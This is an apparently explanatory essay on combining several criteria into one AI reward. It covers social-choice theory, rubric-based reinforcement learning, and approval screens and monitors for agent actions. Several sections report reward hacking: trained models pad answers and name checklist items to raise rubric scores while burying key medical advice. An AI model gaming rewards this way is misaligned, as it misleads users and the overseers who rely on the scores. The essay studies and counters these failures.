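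Let x be the overall value when both get the fruit they like, a the value when only Ann does, s the value when only Bob does, and 0 the value when both get coconuts. Then ½x + ½ × 0 = ½a + ½s, so x = a + s. Bob gets a coconut both when the value is a and when it is 0, so a depends only on Ann's utility. Likewise, s depends only on Bob's.

The theorem concerns weighted sums of each person's utility for the whole outcome. Any such sum with positive weights on A and B is higher for Y than for X, so the developer's averaged reward can't be such a sum. The theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, or whether the utilities measure how well off people are, which is a common objection to using it as an argument for utilitarianism. But neither question affects the choice between X and Y, because both raters prefer Y.

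*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) challenges the premise that a unanimous preference must prevail. In its example, an outside body is deciding whether to build a poor country a free bridge to a rich neighbour. Everyone in the country wants the bridge, but for opposite reasons. One group expects it to end the country's traditional way of life and welcomes that. The other group expects only a little more convenience and would hate to lose the traditions. Mongin calls this *spurious unanimity* and argues that it gives the outside body no reason to build.

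This case has the same structure as the example of the two raters, with probabilities in place of scores. Suppose the first group puts the chance of upheaval at 90%, values upheaval at 1 and values the quieter result at 0. The second group puts the chance at 10%, values upheaval at −8 and values the quieter result at 1. The bridge is then worth 0.9 to the first group and −0.8 + 0.9 = 0.1 to the second. Having no bridge is worth 0, so both groups prefer the bridge.

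If an official averages the beliefs and the values separately, the chance of upheaval becomes 50%, the value of upheaval −3.5 and the value of the quieter result 0.5. On these averages the bridge is worth −1.5, so the official rejects it even though everyone wants it.

A more sophisticated average wouldn't solve the problem. Mongin describes a theorem about people who follow expected utility theory but differ in their probabilities and values. Under some technical conditions, an observer who follows the same theory and respects every unanimous strict preference must adopt one person's probabilities or one person's values. Harsanyi's theorem avoids this conflict because everyone in it uses the same probabilities, much as the two orders of averaging agree when raters give the same scores.

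On Mongin's view, the raters' shared rejection of X gives the developer little reason to reject it, because A rejects X as unsafe and B as unhelpful, and each thinks X is excellent on the dimension the other complains about. He extends the argument to people who agree on all the facts about a bridge but want different consequences from it. But he also says that such spurious unanimity doesn't commit an observer to the opposite choice, so the developer would still need a separate argument for X.

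Whether the developer should choose X depends largely on what the scores mean. If they are estimates of a fact, such as how likely an answer is to cause an injury, the average may be closer to the truth than either rater's scores. If X's true score is 0.6 on both dimensions, raters who learned this would both value X at 0.6 and prefer it to Y, so the developer would have been right to follow the averaged reward.

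But the scores may describe how an answer works for each person, such as whether its tone is hurtful or its explanation is clear. B's comfort with the tone doesn't help A. If both people must use the same answer, X is worse for each of them.

Averaging can also give the wrong answer about facts. In an example from Mongin, two people each draw a ball from an urn containing very few white balls, then put it back. Each sees only their own ball and judges whether the total number of white balls drawn is even. Suppose one ball in 100 is white and both people draw white. Each thinks the other almost certainly drew black, so each gives a 1% chance that the total is even. The average is also 1%, but the total is two. Anyone who hears both answers, including the two people, can work this out. Raters who saw each other's scores and reasons before giving a final verdict might likewise correct a shared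 mistake that averaging would keep.

Asking people to compare whole answers avoids averaging by dimension, but fitting a reward model to their comparisons can reintroduce the problem. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) shows that the usual method, which assumes that the gap between two answers' rewards determines how often people choose one over the other, fails basic requirements of social choice theory. In particular, as *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) explains, even an optimally trained linear reward, which is a weighted sum of an answer's measured features, can rank answer b above answer a when everyone chose a. Such a model has only a few weights to adjust, so it may get a unanimous comparison wrong to fit the others better.

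*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) proves that the failure can also occur with more flexible models, including polynomials of limited degree and neural networks with one hidden layer. It also shows that linear rewards do respect unanimity in an idealised case, where the differences between compared answers are all equally large and spread evenly in every direction. Ge and colleagues designed a linear rule, based on a voting method, that respects unanimous preferences.

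### A compromise that no weights select

Even if everyone agrees on the scores, a weighted sum can make a reasonable answer impossible to choose. Suppose a user asks about combining two medicines, and the system has three possible answers:

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1 | 0 |
| Full instructions without warnings | 0 | 1 |
| Careful partial answer | 0.45 | 0.45 |

If safety has weight w and helpfulness 1 − w, the refusal scores w, the full instructions score 1 − w and the partial answer always scores 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so no weight makes the system choose the partial answer, even though neither of the other two Pareto-dominates it and many people would think it the best of the three.

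A different formula can select the partial answer. *Projection Optimization* (2025) proposes combining objectives with a weighted p-norm, which raises each score to the power p, takes the weighted sum and then raises the result to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is an ordinary weighted sum. With equal weights and p = 0.5, each extreme scores 0.5² = 0.25 and the partial answer still scores 0.45, so the formula selects the partial answer. In this example, so does any positive p below about 0.87. Lower values of p make it harder for a high score to compensate for a low one, so choosing p means deciding how much compensation to allow.

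A system that randomly refuses half the time and gives full instructions the other half averages 0.5 on both dimensions, more than the partial answer's 0.45. A defender of weighted sums could argue that the system therefore doesn't need the partial answer. But each user would get either a useless refusal or dangerous instructions. If an answer is only as good as its weaker dimension, both of those are worth 0, while the partial answer is worth 0.45.

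The order of averaging matters across answers as well as across raters. The random system scores 0.5 if each dimension is first averaged over many answers, but 0 if each answer is first judged as a whole. The first method makes sense when good and bad results offset each other, for example when a company cares about its total costs over thousands of small tasks, but much less sense when one bad answer can injure someone.

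A weighted sum also gives the system no reason to randomise evenly. With equal weights, the refusal, the full instructions and every mixture of the two score 0.5. If the weight on safety rises to 0.51, refusing every time becomes the best policy. To get an even mixture, the developer would have to add something, such as a minimum average score on each dimension.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

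A developer who is unsure how to weight several criteria may weight them equally, but criteria whose scores vary more will still have more influence. If safety scores range from 0.1 to 0.9 and helpfulness scores only from 0.45 to 0.55, safety will decide almost every comparison.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in rubrics checked by a language model, in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. The model is asked whether an answer meets each criterion, and the score measures how much more probable "yes" is than "no" as its reply. A criterion's *reward gain* is its average score for answers that truly meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. If the scores for good and bad spelling differ more than the scores for good and bad tone, spelling has a larger gain and therefore more influence.

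If answer i meets more criteria than answer j, it should get a higher reward. Fan and colleagues split the difference between the two rewards into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B is the difference there would be if every criterion had the average gain, so it depends only on how many more criteria i meets than j. G is the effect of unequal gains, which is positive if i meets the high-gain criteria and negative if j does. E is the rest of the difference, which comes from variation in the judge's scores around their usual levels.

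Suppose a rubric has three criteria with gains of 2, 2 and 10. Answer i meets the first two and answer j meets only the third. The average gain is 4.67, so B is 4.67 ÷ 3 = 1.56. But G is −3.56, so if E is zero the difference is −2, and answer j wins despite meeting fewer criteria.

Rescaling the scores to give every criterion the same gain usually made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it as a remedy. They rescaled using the correct labels, which a developer would rarely have. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the share of groups of answers ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. With two other ways of expressing the judge's scores, each tested on both datasets, accuracy fell in three of four cases.

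Rescaling removes G but can increase E. Suppose the judge's scores typically vary by 2 points on every criterion. After rescaling, this variation is a tenth of the gap between meeting and missing a criterion with a gain of 20, but as large as the gap for a criterion with a gain of 2. Rescaling therefore gives an unreliable criterion the same influence as a reliable one. Unequal gains can also help by chance. On the first dataset, the original scores ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when G favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

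Fan and colleagues propose limiting extreme scores instead, so that no single criterion can dominate. This raised the two accuracy figures to 77.2% and 16.1%. A stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, raised them further, to 84.9% and 37.0%, without any limit. On a separate test set, limiting the stronger judge's scores made the ranking very slightly worse (81.0%, down from 81.6%). In all these figures, the better answer is defined as the one that meets more criteria, so they measure how well a formula counts criteria and not whether people would prefer the answer.

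### Is there always a correct set of weights?

So far each rater has had exact weights, but some philosophers think people often have none, even when they know all the facts. Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must choose between joining the fight against the Nazis and caring for his mother. The student finds neither option better. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to one would settle the choice, but being able to contribute a little more to the fight wouldn't settle it for him. Options like these, where neither is better and they aren't equally good, are called *incommensurable*.

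A weighted sum can't represent a hard choice. It gives each option a number, so either one option scores higher or the two are equal, and if they are equal, any small improvement to one breaks the tie. Listing the options that aren't Pareto-dominated doesn't identify hard choices either. Wang points out that such a list can include options that are equally good, and options that everyone would find it easy to choose between.

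Baum and Slavkovik discuss a content moderation system that must decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it protects the child's dignity, while leaving it up preserves a historical record that is in the public domain. If the considerations are simply counted, they favour leaving it up by two to one. But if one objection is enough to rule an option out, neither option is acceptable. The considerations don't determine which rule is right, so the developer has to choose a rule as well as weights.

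Wang argues that incommensurability is a relation between particular options, not between objectives, so safety and helpfulness can still be compared in some cases. Almost everyone would accept a slightly less helpful answer to avoid a serious danger, even if they couldn't say exactly how much helpfulness a small risk is worth. Some philosophers think that hard choices always have a correct answer and we just don't know it, though Wang describes this as a minority view.

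A developer can allow for either possibility by using a range of weights and preferring one answer to another only if it scores higher under every weighting in the range. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon show in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* that when people and society may leave some options unranked, a set of weighted sums replaces the single sum in Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose any safety weight from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable in the medicine example. Then neither the refusal nor the full instructions ranks above the other, and adding 0.05 to the refusal's helpfulness doesn't change that, just as a small improvement didn't settle the student's choice. The developer can also still choose the careful partial answer, because neither the refusal nor the full instructions beats it at every weight in the range. But an answer scoring 0.25 on both dimensions loses to both of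 them at every weight in the range, so the developer can reject it without choosing a single weight.

Someone still has to choose among the answers that remain. A developer could refer these cases to a person, but Wang argues that this won't be enough in many settings. A self-driving car, for example, has to choose a path at every moment. Its planner usually picks the path that minimises a weighted sum of penalties for poor safety, comfort and progress, with weights that engineers set using test scenarios.

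## What happens when a model is trained on separately scored criteria?

The weights in a self-driving car's planner affect which of the available paths it chooses, but not which paths exist. Training a language model on a weighted sum, however, changes the answers it writes, including kinds that nobody had in mind when choosing the weights. Training makes answers that exploit a weakness in the combining rule more common, so a weakness that rarely matters for ordinary answers can come to matter a great deal.

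*Reward hacking* occurs when a model raises its reward while getting worse at what its developers wanted. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) defines a version that is a property of the combined reward rather than of any one score. It occurs when every way of answering that maximises the combined reward is worse, by the true standard, than some alternative with a lower combined reward.

### How rubric training works

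Rubric-based reinforcement learning descends from two lines of work of 2023 and 2024: fine-grained RLHF, in which people marked separate kinds of fault in an answer, and reward models that scored several attributes separately. It is meant for tasks such as medical advice, where no program can check the result. One round of training has four steps:

1. A developer or another language model writes a rubric for a prompt.
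2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt, often eight.
3. A judge checks each answer against each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward.
4. An algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that beat the group's average, and less likely to write answers like the rest.

The usual formula in the third step is a weighted sum:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₘ)

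Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. Some rubrics also subtract points for faults. When verdicts are yes or no, the weights fix each criterion's share of the reward. Fan and colleagues found that graded scores can distort these shares.

In the fourth step, most of the studies below use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. An answer that misses the most important criterion can therefore become more likely if it earns more points than the other seven answers in its group. If all eight answers get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

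### Scores rose while answers got worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the most direct test so far of whether adding up scores on separate criteria harms the trained model. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two open models with about 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical questions. They repeated each main training run with three random seeds.

The researchers measured the results in two ways on HealthBench, a collection of health conversations. *Coverage* is the score on detailed criteria written for each conversation, and is the figure published work usually reports. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training. One of these criteria is whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly or buries it in other text.

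Training on a weighted sum raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the smaller model's training and tested it every 50 steps, most of the drop came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9.

After training, the model wrote answers about four times as long. When one user wrote only "My baby has a fever," the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that a referral shouldn't be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care.

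Two language models also compared answers from before and after training, without being shown a rubric. Excluding ties and inconsistent verdicts, the answer from before training was chosen in 65.7% of pairs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 93.6% by GPT-5.6-luna. So the drop isn't just a result of how the physicians worded their criteria.

### Why a sum rewards the easiest criteria

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i, and W the total weight. The expected reward is then

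(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ) / W

Raising pᵢ by a small amount raises the expected score by wᵢ/W times that amount. This rate doesn't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet or on whether the answer meets any of the others.

Suppose two criteria have equal weight. One requires the right decision about whether a baby needs a doctor, and the other requires a reminder to give fluids. If the same amount of training would raise the probability of meeting the first from 0.30 to 0.32 and the second from 0.30 to 0.80, improving the reminder adds 25 times as much reward. Even if the decision had three times the weight, improving the reminder would add more than eight times as much.

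This argument shows where the reward is easiest to find, but it doesn't prove that an algorithm will go there. The researchers tested its prediction before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring the change in reward on a 100-point scale:

- Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it added 7.3 points.
- Deleting the most important recommendation cost 0.9 points.
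- Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test added 0.3 points.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning added 1.1 points.

The second and third changes are no larger than the effect of a harmless rewording. An answer could therefore drop its key advice, name one more item and still score higher. Training gave the model a clear incentive to compensate in this way.

A conjunctive rule changes the incentive. Suppose a group of criteria has total weight W_G, and an answer gets this weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. If the criteria are independent, the group's expected contribution is W_G/W times the product of their probabilities. Raising pᵢ by a small amount then adds this much per unit:

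(W_G / W) × (the product of the other probabilities in the group)

For example, suppose a rubric has one group of three equally weighted criteria. Two are easy, and the model meets each 90% of the time. The third is a key decision that it gets right 20% of the time. Under a sum, improving on any criterion increases the expected reward at a rate of 1/3. Under the conjunctive rule, the rate is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for the key decision and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for an easy criterion, so the model gains most from improving on the criterion it meets least often.

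The conjunctive rule makes the criteria reinforce one another, like the hotel room and the ferry ticket, so it suits criteria that people value only together. In the rubric for a child's fever, an answer with the wrong dose could get five of the seven points. If the warning signs and the dose formed one conjunctive group worth six points, that answer would lose all six and get at most one.

### Changing only the combining rule

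The study's main experiment keeps every criterion word for word and changes how the verdicts combine. One version sorts the criteria into two to five groups and applies the conjunctive rule within each. Another has the judge read the whole list and give a single score from 1 to 10. Other versions keep the sum and change something else. The results for the smaller model, averaged over three seeds, were:

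| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the same criteria instead of summing them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the worst of the three grouped runs scored higher (31.9) than the best summed run (28.4). With the larger model, appropriateness was 11.4 points higher with grouping than with summing.

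To get shorter answers, the researchers halved the maximum length. This cut the average from 11,700 characters to 6,800, but appropriateness barely changed. Length may still have had some effect, since the untrained model's answers averaged only 3,000 characters. But the model trained on conjunctive groups scored 7.8 points higher with answers averaging 10,400 characters, so length can't explain the difference between the two rules.

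The new weights tripled the value of critical criteria, removed credit for formatting and duplicates, and penalised unnecessary tests. They didn't help either, which is what we would expect from the arithmetic about the fluids reminder. Weights that change during training may work better. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) also found that fixed weights steer a model towards whichever dimensions are easiest. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, they shifted weight towards dimensions that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving, and report better results than with fixed weights on reasoning, writing with citations and open-ended tasks.

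The last row of the table shows ProRubric, the method the study proposes. A language model sorts the criteria into groups and rewrites each group as a short paragraph, without anyone annotating which criteria depend on which. Each paragraph ends with a *failure clause*, which names a fault that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. For a question about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric sorted 32 criteria into four groups, covering recognising an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication.

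The version with one overall score and a version that gave partial credit for each group (36.3) both did as well as ProRubric. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring each criterion separately and adding the results, but not evidence that a strict conjunctive rule is the best replacement. However, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) points out that a single score is harder to trace to individual criteria.

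### Where the finding is weaker

None of these changes to the combining rule restored the appropriateness the model had before training. ProRubric scored 36.8 on appropriateness, compared with 54.1 for the untrained model, and with the larger model it scored 45.8, compared with 62.5. Judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of decided pairs, but GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. One likely reason for the lower appropriateness is that ProRubric, whose answers averaged 9,800 characters, still adds up points across groups, so extra material still raises the score.

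The researchers describe this as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out much of what the detailed criteria require. But their results suggest the trade-off is avoidable. When they trained the model to imitate example answers, it scored 66.3 for appropriateness and matched ProRubric's coverage. Each example was the best of six by rubric score, so using rubric scores to pick examples did not do the same harm. However, with the larger model, imitation lowered the score on a difficult science test by 12 points.

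A penalty for moving away from the untrained model's behaviour also helped, especially with ProRubric. With a moderate penalty, ProRubric scored 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, while the weighted sum scored 27.9 and 27.7. With a strong penalty, both models stayed close to the untrained one, and ProRubric's lead shrank to 4.3 points, just short of the 5 points the researchers had specified in advance.

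The results also depend heavily on the subject. The researchers trained separate models for four kinds of task and scored them on four general criteria, such as addressing the main request first and avoiding repetition. The last two columns show how often each judge preferred the untrained model to the one trained on a sum, among decided pairs:

| Task | Change under a sum | Change under ProRubric | DeepSeek-V4-Pro prefers untrained | GPT-5.6-luna prefers untrained |
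|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Training on the plain sum improved writing, and both judges almost always preferred the trained model. The study's results don't fully explain why. Naming a checklist item added almost nothing to the score under the writing rubrics, which removed the easiest way to gain points. But including unrequested material still raised the score by 18.9 points, nearly as much as in medicine (22.7), and the writing model improved anyway.

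In science, changing only the combining rule helped little. Grouping the original criteria or scoring them as one list recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require work such as deriving a particular quantity, so just naming items didn't raise the score. The two judges disagreed almost completely about whether training had made the science answers worse. The trained model's answers were more complete but less focused, and the judges apparently weighed those qualities differently.

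All these verdicts come from language models. On answers that physicians had also graded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62 on a measure of agreement with individual physicians, close to the average physician's 0.65. On complex answers, however, it scored 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57. The measured drop in appropriateness also depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but only 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge.

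No other group appears to have repeated the experiment yet. Both models are small compared with commercial assistants. The researchers tested only single replies, whereas a doctor would ask questions before giving advice about a baby with a fever.

### Do rubrics leave out what matters?

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already reported that judges with a rubric preferred a trained model while judges without one preferred the original. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a different cause, which is that rubrics omit many of the ways an answer can be bad.

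One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions and had three leading models from different companies evaluate the results. In the medical run with a strong training judge, evaluators who saw the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but those who didn't see it preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

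Mahmoud and colleagues then classified 12,956 rubric criteria. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require the judge to check whether a claim is true, or that forbid something, carried 8.6%. This is natural, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind of criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share they met of the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

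Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. They didn't change the rubrics and retrain the model to see whether the problem went away, and they ran each configuration with only one seed.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* comes close to the missing experiment. The researchers added one criterion to every medical rubric, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, and gave it as much weight as an average group of criteria. With the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as putting the original criteria into conjunctive groups did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1.

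Both explanations therefore seem partly right. A conjunctive rule can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, and enough easy points can still outweigh a new criterion in a sum. But the experiment probably overstates the new criterion's benefit, because that criterion covers nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of cases in which the training judge had marked the untrained model's answers as failing the new criterion, and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted.

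The judge is a third source of trouble. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, all three evaluators rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21%. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test environment that adds known biases to a judge so researchers can see when a model begins to exploit them.

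The proposed remedies depend on the diagnosis. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so the rubric varies between steps. With either method, a high score on one included criterion can still offset a low score on another when the scores are summed.

### Making some criteria essential

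Developers can also apply a conjunctive rule only to the criteria that matter most, which is called *gating*. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides each rubric into essential and additional criteria. An answer gets no reward if it fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Otherwise it gets the weighted sum of all its scores. The additional criteria can then distinguish between good answers, but they can't make up for failing an essential one.

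They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, and compared their method with ordinary training that checks only the final answer. Average scores across 15 benchmarks were:

| Training data | Final answer only | Gated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The untrained model scored 73.5. The gains are consistent but small, and it's unclear how much of them came from the gate, because the method also used software to check answers wherever possible, hid the correct answers from the model that extracted each response, and rescaled scores within each group of answers. Yu and colleagues didn't compare the full method with the same method using a plain sum.

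*FACES* (2026) compares combining rules on candidate replies in emotional-support conversations. Under a plain sum, 2.4% of the top-ranked quarter of replies were critical failures. There were none under a gated rule or under a geometric mean, which a very low score on any dimension pulls down sharply. But within groups of replies to the same prompt, the gated rule still gave a critical failure the most encouragement in 11.1% of groups, compared with 14.9% for the sum. Training methods that compare replies only within a group can reward a bad reply when the others are no better.

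The strictest rule gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule to test how well models follow complex instructions. Experts wrote the prompts and their criteria, with an average of about six to ten criteria per prompt, depending on the kind of instruction. GPT-5, the best model tested, met every criterion on 77.9% of prompts, averaged over three kinds of instruction. The rule suits instructions because a user who asks for a formal letter under 200 words usually wants both.

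### What do strict rules cost?

If a model meets each of ten criteria 90% of the time, and successes are independent, it meets all ten only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). A conjunctive rule, which rewards only answers that meet every criterion, gives no reward to the other 65% of answers, even though most of them miss only one or two criteria.

This makes learning harder, because GRPO needs answers in the same group to get different rewards. Suppose a model early in training meets each of the ten criteria 60% of the time, independently of the others. An answer then has a 0.6% chance of meeting all ten, so about 95% of groups of eight contain no successful answer, and the model learns nothing from them. If the reward were the sum of the ten scores, almost every group would contain answers with different rewards.

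The same problem appeared in the September study. When the researchers merged all of a rubric's criteria into one group, all eight answers in a set received the same reward about two thirds of the time. Appropriateness was as high as with several groups (36.9), but coverage was lower (33.5 versus 35.0).

Using several groups is a compromise. If the ten criteria form groups of three, three and four, a model that meets each criterion 60% of the time completes at least one group in about 47% of its answers. This gives it some reward to learn from, but success on one group can again make up for failure on another. Whoever chooses the groups has to decide which failures should never be offset.

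Another compromise is to make the gate gradual. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026) recommends multiplying the reward for good behaviour by a smooth function of correctness, so that a partly correct answer still gets some of that reward. It warns that on very hard tasks, where almost no answer is correct, a gate that is too strict leaves the model with nothing to learn from.

A plain sum has the opposite weakness later in training. *CompoWorld* (2026) reports that its agents already met most of the easy criteria before reinforcement learning began, so their rubric scores were high even though they still struggled to complete whole tasks. A reward focused on completion then improved results by an average of 1.2 points across eight benchmarks, though performance fell slightly on one. A developer might therefore begin with partial credit and make the rule stricter as the model improves.

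Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a statistical model of the kind used to mark exams. It uses the whole pattern of verdicts to estimate one underlying quality, and gives more weight to criteria that better distinguish good answers from bad ones. Training with this method gave an average score on four sets of tasks that was 1.7 points higher than with standard GRPO. The method assumes that all the criteria measure the same quality, which is doubtful when one concerns safety and another style.

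The judge's mistakes also matter more under strict rules. One wrong verdict changes a summed reward slightly, but under a conjunctive rule it can remove the reward for an entire group. Mahmoud and colleagues' stronger judge agreed with their panel on 92% of medical criteria, and their weaker judge on 83%. If each judge's errors were independent, all ten verdicts on an answer would match the panel's only about 44% of the time for the stronger judge and about 15% for the weaker one.

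Judges also make mistakes on criteria that require two things. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel refused. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was giving credit when the answer contained only one of the two things required. ProRubric may be especially prone to this mistake because its judge gives a single verdict on each group of criteria. A developer could instead collect a verdict on every criterion and have software give credit only if the whole group is met, but then a single wrong "no" would deny a good answer credit for the whole group.

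## What happens when people approve an agent's steps one at a time?

A person who judges consistently and knows everything accepted so far can't end up worse off than the default by approving an agent's steps one at a time. Most approval prompts don't provide that knowledge. In Wang and colleagues' survey of agent systems, most prompts in production showed one raw command on a single line, and some showed only the question "Allow this action?"

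In Hossain and colleagues' invoice case, the approval prompt shows only the tool, the recipient and the file name. The violation is cumulative because the reviewer can't see from this that the file contains raw invoice rows instead of the summary totals the user allowed. Sending the same file to a stranger would be a local violation, since the reviewer could detect it from the recipient's name alone.

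Always approving or always rejecting each kind of step can't prevent violations that result from several steps together without also blocking useful work. For example, copying invoice rows into a file on the user's own computer is harmless, and sending the auditor a file is part of the task, but the combination breaks the user's instruction.

Even when software displays earlier steps, they may be hidden by the time a reviewer needs them. For example, Mozannar and colleagues' Magentic-UI collapses the agent's actions once the agent completes a step of the plan. This keeps the screen readable, but a reviewer may have to reopen an old step to learn what went into a file.

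### Does it help to show the earlier steps?

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, whom they recruited through social media. Each screen had 20 users, and each user made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests broke the instructions that came with the task. The results were:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
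|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of all steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last screen is Hossain and colleagues' own design, the *Cumulative Consent Ledger*. It quotes the user's instructions at the top and shows the exact transfer awaiting approval. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the earlier events that support this statement. The screen leaves the reviewer to decide whether the transfer breaks the instructions.

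About three quarters of the fall in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts. The evidence that organising those facts helps is much weaker. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for factors such as task type and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have made no difference. They also didn't preregister the study, so they hadn't publicly committed to an analysis before collecting the data.

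The ledger also seems to have failed on some of the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests of this kind with each screen. A single sentence may not be enough to explain how data passed through several files, and Hossain and colleagues suggest showing the chain as a diagram or a step-by-step derivation. But 30 decisions per screen are too few to tell whether the ledger helps less in these cases.

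More information also made people slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests, which matters more when violations are rare. Suppose only 100 of 10,000 requests are violations and people approve the same shares as in the study. Replacing the short description with the ledger would prevent about 31 violations but block about 580 more harmless requests, or roughly 19 for each violation prevented. That is worthwhile if the violations are leaks of confidential data, but probably not if they are minor breaches that the user can easily undo. People might also behave differently when violations are rare, but the study can't show whether they would.

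### Can software keep track of the earlier steps?

The volunteers worked with correct statements about each request's consequences, which software would have to produce in real use. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records what the agent does, without relying on the agent's own account. Whenever the agent creates a file from other files, the monitor records all of them as the new file's ancestors. The monitor must also check how the agent derived the new file, because even a legitimate file of totals comes from raw invoice rows.

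In tests at 120 points where an agent was about to commit a violation, the monitor flagged 107 (89.2%), missed seven and reported that it had too little evidence to decide on the other six. It also wrongly flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions. It caught 95% of local violations and 86% of cumulative ones. Without its memory of earlier events, it caught only 20% of the cumulative violations.

Hossain and colleagues also used the monitor to block actions automatically, including those it couldn't judge. They tested two small open models as agents, and the number of runs with unauthorised effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs.

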